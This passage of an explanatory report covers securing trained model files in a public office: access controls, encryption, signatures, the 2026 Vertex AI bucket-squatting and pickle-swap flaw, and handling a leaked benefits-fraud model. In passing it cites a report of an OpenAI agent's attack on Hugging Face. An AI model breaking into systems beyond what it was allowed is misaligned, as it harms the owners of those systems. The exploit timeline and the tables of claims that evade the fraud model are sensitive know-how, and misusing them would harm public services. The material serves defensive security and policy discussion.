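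With this arrangement, someone who steals the training account's password can upload a malicious pickle, but the server won't load it unless somebody approves that version. Someone who breaks into the server can read the model but can't plant a replacement for the server to load next time. Some storage services can't let an account add files without also letting it overwrite them. On those services, the office would have to check that nobody had changed a file since its approval.

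The approver should be someone other than the person who trained the model. In a team of three this is inconvenient, and people may start approving versions without looking at them.

Whoever administers the cloud account can still change all these permissions. The office needs at least one administrator, but it can have few of them and record what they do.

### Encryption with the key held elsewhere

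Cloud providers usually encrypt the files they store and decrypt them automatically for any account with permission to read them. This protects the office if a thief takes a disk from the data centre, but not if an analyst has read access they shouldn't have.

The office can encrypt the model before uploading it and keep the key in a key-management service, a separate system that holds keys and controls who may use them. The server fetches the encrypted file from the bucket, gets permission to use the key and decrypts the model in memory. Without permission to use the key, an analyst or backup administrator who can open the bucket can't read the model. Neither can a stranger if someone makes the bucket public by mistake.

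This works only if different people hold the permissions for the storage bucket and the encryption key. If one administrator controls both, an attacker needs only that administrator's password. Encryption also doesn't protect the model on the server, which has to hold a readable copy to make predictions.

### Access logs

A storage service can record which account read or wrote each file, but some services record reads only if the customer turns this on. The organization should send the log somewhere that the people whose access it records can't edit it.

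File logs are much easier to monitor than query logs. The benefits server reads its model when it starts, perhaps once a week, and the training account writes a new one a few times a year. The office could therefore set an alert for any other read or write and get very few false alarms.

An access log records only activity in its own storage location. If an engineer downloads a model file with permission and later emails it to a friend, the bucket's log shows only the download.

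### Hashes, HMAC and signatures

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single coefficient gives a completely different code. The server can calculate the hash of the model file it has fetched and refuse to load the file if the hash doesn't match the expected one.

If the expected hash is in the same folder as the model, an attacker who can replace the model can calculate a new hash and replace that too. HMAC prevents this because the attacker would also need the secret key. But the server has to hold that key to check the file, so anyone who breaks into the server can calculate a valid HMAC for a file of their own.

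A digital signature uses two keys. The office signs the model with a private key, which it keeps off the server. The server checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create signatures.

| Method | Who can make a replacement that passes the check |
|---|---|
| Hash kept beside the model | Anyone who can write to the folder |
| Hash kept in the server's software | Anyone who can change the software |
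| HMAC | Anyone who has the secret key, which the server also holds |
| Digital signature | Anyone who has the private key, or who can change the public key on the server |

None of these methods reveals that someone has read the file. Copying a file doesn't change its bytes, so the original and the copy both pass the hash and signature checks.

The server should read the file into memory once, then check and load that same copy. If it checks the file in the bucket and then fetches it again to load, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads. An attacker can also put back an old model with a valid signature, perhaps one with a weakness that the office has since fixed. To prevent this, the office can sign the version number along with the model and have the server reject any version except the approved one.

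### The Vertex AI flaw

In 2026, a flaw in Google's software let an outsider read and replace a customer's model without any permission from the customer. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes how Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found and tested the flaw.

Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for training and running models. Customers upload a model with a Python library, which first copies the file to a storage bucket. If the customer hadn't chosen a bucket, the library built a name from the customer's project ID and region, such as my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1. No two buckets in Google's cloud can have the same name, so the library created a bucket only if the name wasn't taken. If it was, the library used the existing bucket without checking who owned it.

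An attacker could create the bucket first, in their own project, and allow anyone with a Google Cloud login to read it and add files to it. The attacker needed only an account and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The attack also depended on two things about the victim:

- The victim hadn't chosen a bucket for the upload.
- The victim's default bucket for that region didn't exist yet.

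The second condition protected established customers who already had the bucket, but not new ones, or old ones starting work in a new region.

After the upload, the attacker had about two and a half seconds before Google's service read the file. That is too short for a person, so Hadad used a small program that started whenever a new file arrived. It downloaded the original model and put a malicious one in its place. In the test, the sequence went like this:

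| Seconds after the upload | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The victim's model, a file of 601 bytes, was in the attacker's bucket |
| 0.80 | The attacker's program had detected it |
| 1.43 | The program had replaced it with a malicious file of 2,945 bytes |
| 2.46 | Google's service read the malicious file |

When the victim deployed the model, the server loaded the file with joblib and ran the attacker's code. The code sent the attacker a temporary access token for the service account running the model. That account had far more access than it needed. In Unit 42's test environment, it could read models from other deployments, including a complete neural network with its trained weights. It could also list the names of the datasets and tables in the victim's project.

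Unit 42 tested versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library and reported the flaw on 5 March. Google released a partial fix on 31 March, in version 1.144.0, which added a random string to the bucket's name so that nobody could guess it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, also checks that the bucket belongs to the customer. Hadad recommends installing that version or later and choosing the bucket explicitly. The Hacker News (2026) adds that customers should check every place where the library runs, including notebooks and automated jobs, because an old copy would still have the flaw. It also reports that in February Google patched another Vertex AI flaw involving predictable bucket names.

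Hadad describes a demonstration and doesn't mention any real victims. A victim would have found the attack hard to notice, because the upload would have succeeded as usual and any record of the attacker reading the file would have been in the attacker's project. Careful permissions on the victim's own buckets wouldn't have helped, because the file would never have reached those buckets.

If the victim had signed the model before uploading it, and the server had checked the signature before loading it, the malicious code wouldn't have run, but the attacker would still have had the original model. Encrypting the model before the upload would have kept it secret, but the victim would then have needed a server program that could decrypt it, instead of the ready-made Google program used in the test.

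A break-in at the company that stores a model could also expose the model. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, however, the company's own report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content accessed, so no customer's private model files were exposed.

### Retiring a model

When the office replaces its model, the old file is still worth protecting, because attacks that work on the old model may work on the new one. The office should delete it from all seven places, including the notebook results and the old container images. Some buckets keep previous versions of files after deletion. This helps if an attacker has overwritten a model, but someone has to delete those versions separately.

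Model files are hardest to delete from backups, since few offices can remove a single file from a year of nightly copies. If the office encrypted every stored copy, it can delete the key instead, which makes them all unreadable. Copies that somebody has already decrypted stay readable.

The office may have to keep one copy of the old model, because a claimant might appeal against a decision it influenced. For the benefits model, the office could keep the four numbers, the cut-off and the dates of use instead of the pickle. An office with a large ensemble would have to keep the file, preferably encrypted and with only one or two people able to open it.

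### After a file has leaked

If the office publishes its code repository and finds out a week later that the history contains the model, it should delete the file immediately to prevent further downloads. But deletion doesn't remove the copies people already have. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, UK government guidance from May 2026, warns that making a repository private may not stop a capable attacker from getting the code. Popular repositories often have copies elsewhere, and researchers or attackers may have copied even obscure ones.

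This happened when NHS England began closing its repositories in the same month. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, a government unit for health technology, wrote on his blog, shkspr.mobi, that he had helped to back up every NHS repository. Their licences allow anyone to publish the copies. Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) describes a wider public archive of code that the UK government has removed, which seems to contain more miscellaneous code than secrets. People can copy a model file as easily as they can copy code.

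The office therefore has to assume that somebody has the model, and make the copy less useful. The quickest way is to change the cut-off. If the office flags claims with a probability of at least 0.4 instead of 0.5, it flags any claim with a z of about −0.41 or more. The claimant who scored 0.7, and who could get down to −0.1 by hiding one past claim, would no longer pass. The table of passing claims that a fraudster could draw up from the leaked file would now be wrong in five of its ten entries:

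| Years at address | New account, cut-off 0.5 | New account, cut-off 0.4 | Older account, cut-off 0.5 | Older account, cut-off 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Each wrong entry is too high by only one claim, so a fraudster who leaves a wider margin will still get through. The office will also have to check more honest people, and it may not have the staff to do this for long.

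Retraining takes longer and may achieve less than the office expects. In the earlier example, both lies still worked on the retrained model. Retraining helps more if the office also adds an input that isn't in the leaked file, particularly one that claimants can't see or change.

The office could also check some passing claims at random. If it checks one in 20, a gang that submits 50 claims, all designed to pass, has about an 8% chance of avoiding every check (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). The gang can't improve those odds by studying the model. The office can run random checks before a leak as well as after one, and can use the results to measure how much fraud the model is missing.

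Claims that passed while the model file was public need a second look. If people were using the file, an unusual number of claims might fall just below the cut-off. A sudden cluster there is unlikely to happen by accident, so it would be a good reason to check those claims by hand.

Assessing the exposure of personal data is a separate job that depends on what was in the file. The scikit-learn version of the benefits model contains no claims, but an R version or a notebook might contain all of them. The Analysis Function guidance says that everyone who works on open code should know how to report an accidental disclosure to their data protection officer. The assessment can't wait until the office has retrained its model, because there is a 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach. If the model stores no records, the office can run membership and attribute inference tests on the leaked version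 to find out whose data it might reveal.

Changing the model, for example by choosing a new cut-off, doesn't help the people whose records were in the leaked file. They can't change what they claimed last year, so the office may need to tell them about the leak.

If an intruder caused the leak, the office also has to find out whether the intruder could write to the file. The server should stop loading the model until someone has checked the file's hash against a trusted one. If the server has already loaded a malicious version, the office should rebuild the server and replace every password and key the server could read.

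### The dispute over open code

UK government policy is that departments should normally publish the code they write with public money. NHS England departed from this policy in 2026, when its guidance to staff made all code repositories private by default from 11 May, with exceptions only for an "explicit and exceptional need", according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*. NHS England argued in the guidance that new AI models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could analyse large amounts of code. A spokesperson described the restriction as temporary.

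OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) describes guidance on AI and open code from the UK's Government Digital Service and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The guidance accepts that published code can make an attacker's work slightly faster, and that AI may increase this advantage. But it attributes most of the risk to software weaknesses and slow repairs, which closing a repository doesn't fix. It recommends keeping code open by default and warns that keeping code private can create a false sense of security.

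The guidance allows exceptions, but they should be narrow and have a time limit. A department that wants to close some code should write a short threat model that sets out who the attacker is, what they would gain from publication and how this could realistically cause harm. A guest post published by OpenSSF, an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, complains that NHS England never published a threat model.

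Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Digital Health News, called the closure a "sensible temporary step" but expected a published assessment of the threat.

Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, written for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for open code, found no sign by late November that the supposedly temporary measure was being reversed. About a third of the repositories belonging to four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since May, including code for producing health statistics. Other departments have continued to publish code. Stevens (2026), in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source*, explains why the UK's housing ministry opened the code of a system for managing data on homes for Ukrainian refugees, though she accepts that some code may need to stay private for security.

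The government guidance is more convincing about code. Other people already had copies of NHS England's old code, so closing the repositories could protect only what its programmers wrote afterwards. But the guidance gives no figures for how much time published code saves an attacker, and if AI greatly increases that saving, closing repositories could become the better choice.

### Whether the argument covers trained parameters

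Neither the government guidance nor the Analysis Function guidance discusses trained parameters, but both contain exceptions that would cover the benefits model. The government guidance assumes that public repositories leave out "security controls or thresholds" that would make a system much easier to exploit. The Analysis Function guidance's list of code that should not be open includes counter-fraud code, which it describes as code for assessing and flagging potential criminal activity.

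There is still a case for publishing the parameters, because outsiders can find faults in a model as well as in a program. For example, if two people each have a new account and one past claim, the one who has just moved house scores 0.3 and gets checked, while the one who moved a year ago scores −0.1 and doesn't. A charity that works with refugees or private renters would see from the coefficients that the model makes people who move often more likely to be checked, and could ask the office to justify it. The code alone wouldn't reveal this, because it would be the same if the coefficient for a recent move were zero.

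Secrecy also tends to fail eventually. A caseworker can recover the benefits model from four probabilities, and former employees may remember it. An office that relies on fraudsters not knowing the coefficients may neglect to verify claimants' statements. The government guidance warns about this false sense of security.

The case against publishing a model's parameters is that a fraudster can use them to work out exactly which claims will pass. Any model that lets most claims through without a check has a decision boundary between the claims it passes and the ones it flags, and retraining can move that boundary but not remove it. A flaw in published code is different because programmers can fix it, and knowing about it is then no use to an attacker.

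Published parameters also save an attacker more work than published code does. Someone reading code has to find a weakness, which may not exist, and then work out how to exploit it, while working out how to exploit the benefits model takes only multiplication and addition. In the terms of the government's threat model, the attacker is a dishonest claimant who can use the published parameters to calculate the smallest lie that works, and the harm occurs when they report one past claim instead of two. This seems specific enough to justify an exception.

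The second answer is stronger for the benefits model, as long as claimants can influence what the office believes about them. It is much weaker for a model like the one that predicts whether intensive-care patients will survive, because those patients gain nothing from a wrong prediction. If a privacy test finds no leak of training data from such a model, the arguments for open code apply to its parameters almost unchanged.

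The office can still publish the program that applies the model, with made-up coefficients and dummy data so that others can run it. It can also publish how often the model wrongly flags different groups, including people who have recently moved, and let an independent auditor see the real coefficients in confidence. This gives the public less than publishing the coefficients would, because people have to trust the auditor and the office's choice of groups.

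The government guidance recommends a time limit on secrecy, but publishing the old coefficients whenever the office retrains would reveal most of the new model if the two models are similar. Before publishing, the office could find claims that pass under the old coefficients and count how many the new model would flag. If it would flag very few, the old coefficients should stay private.
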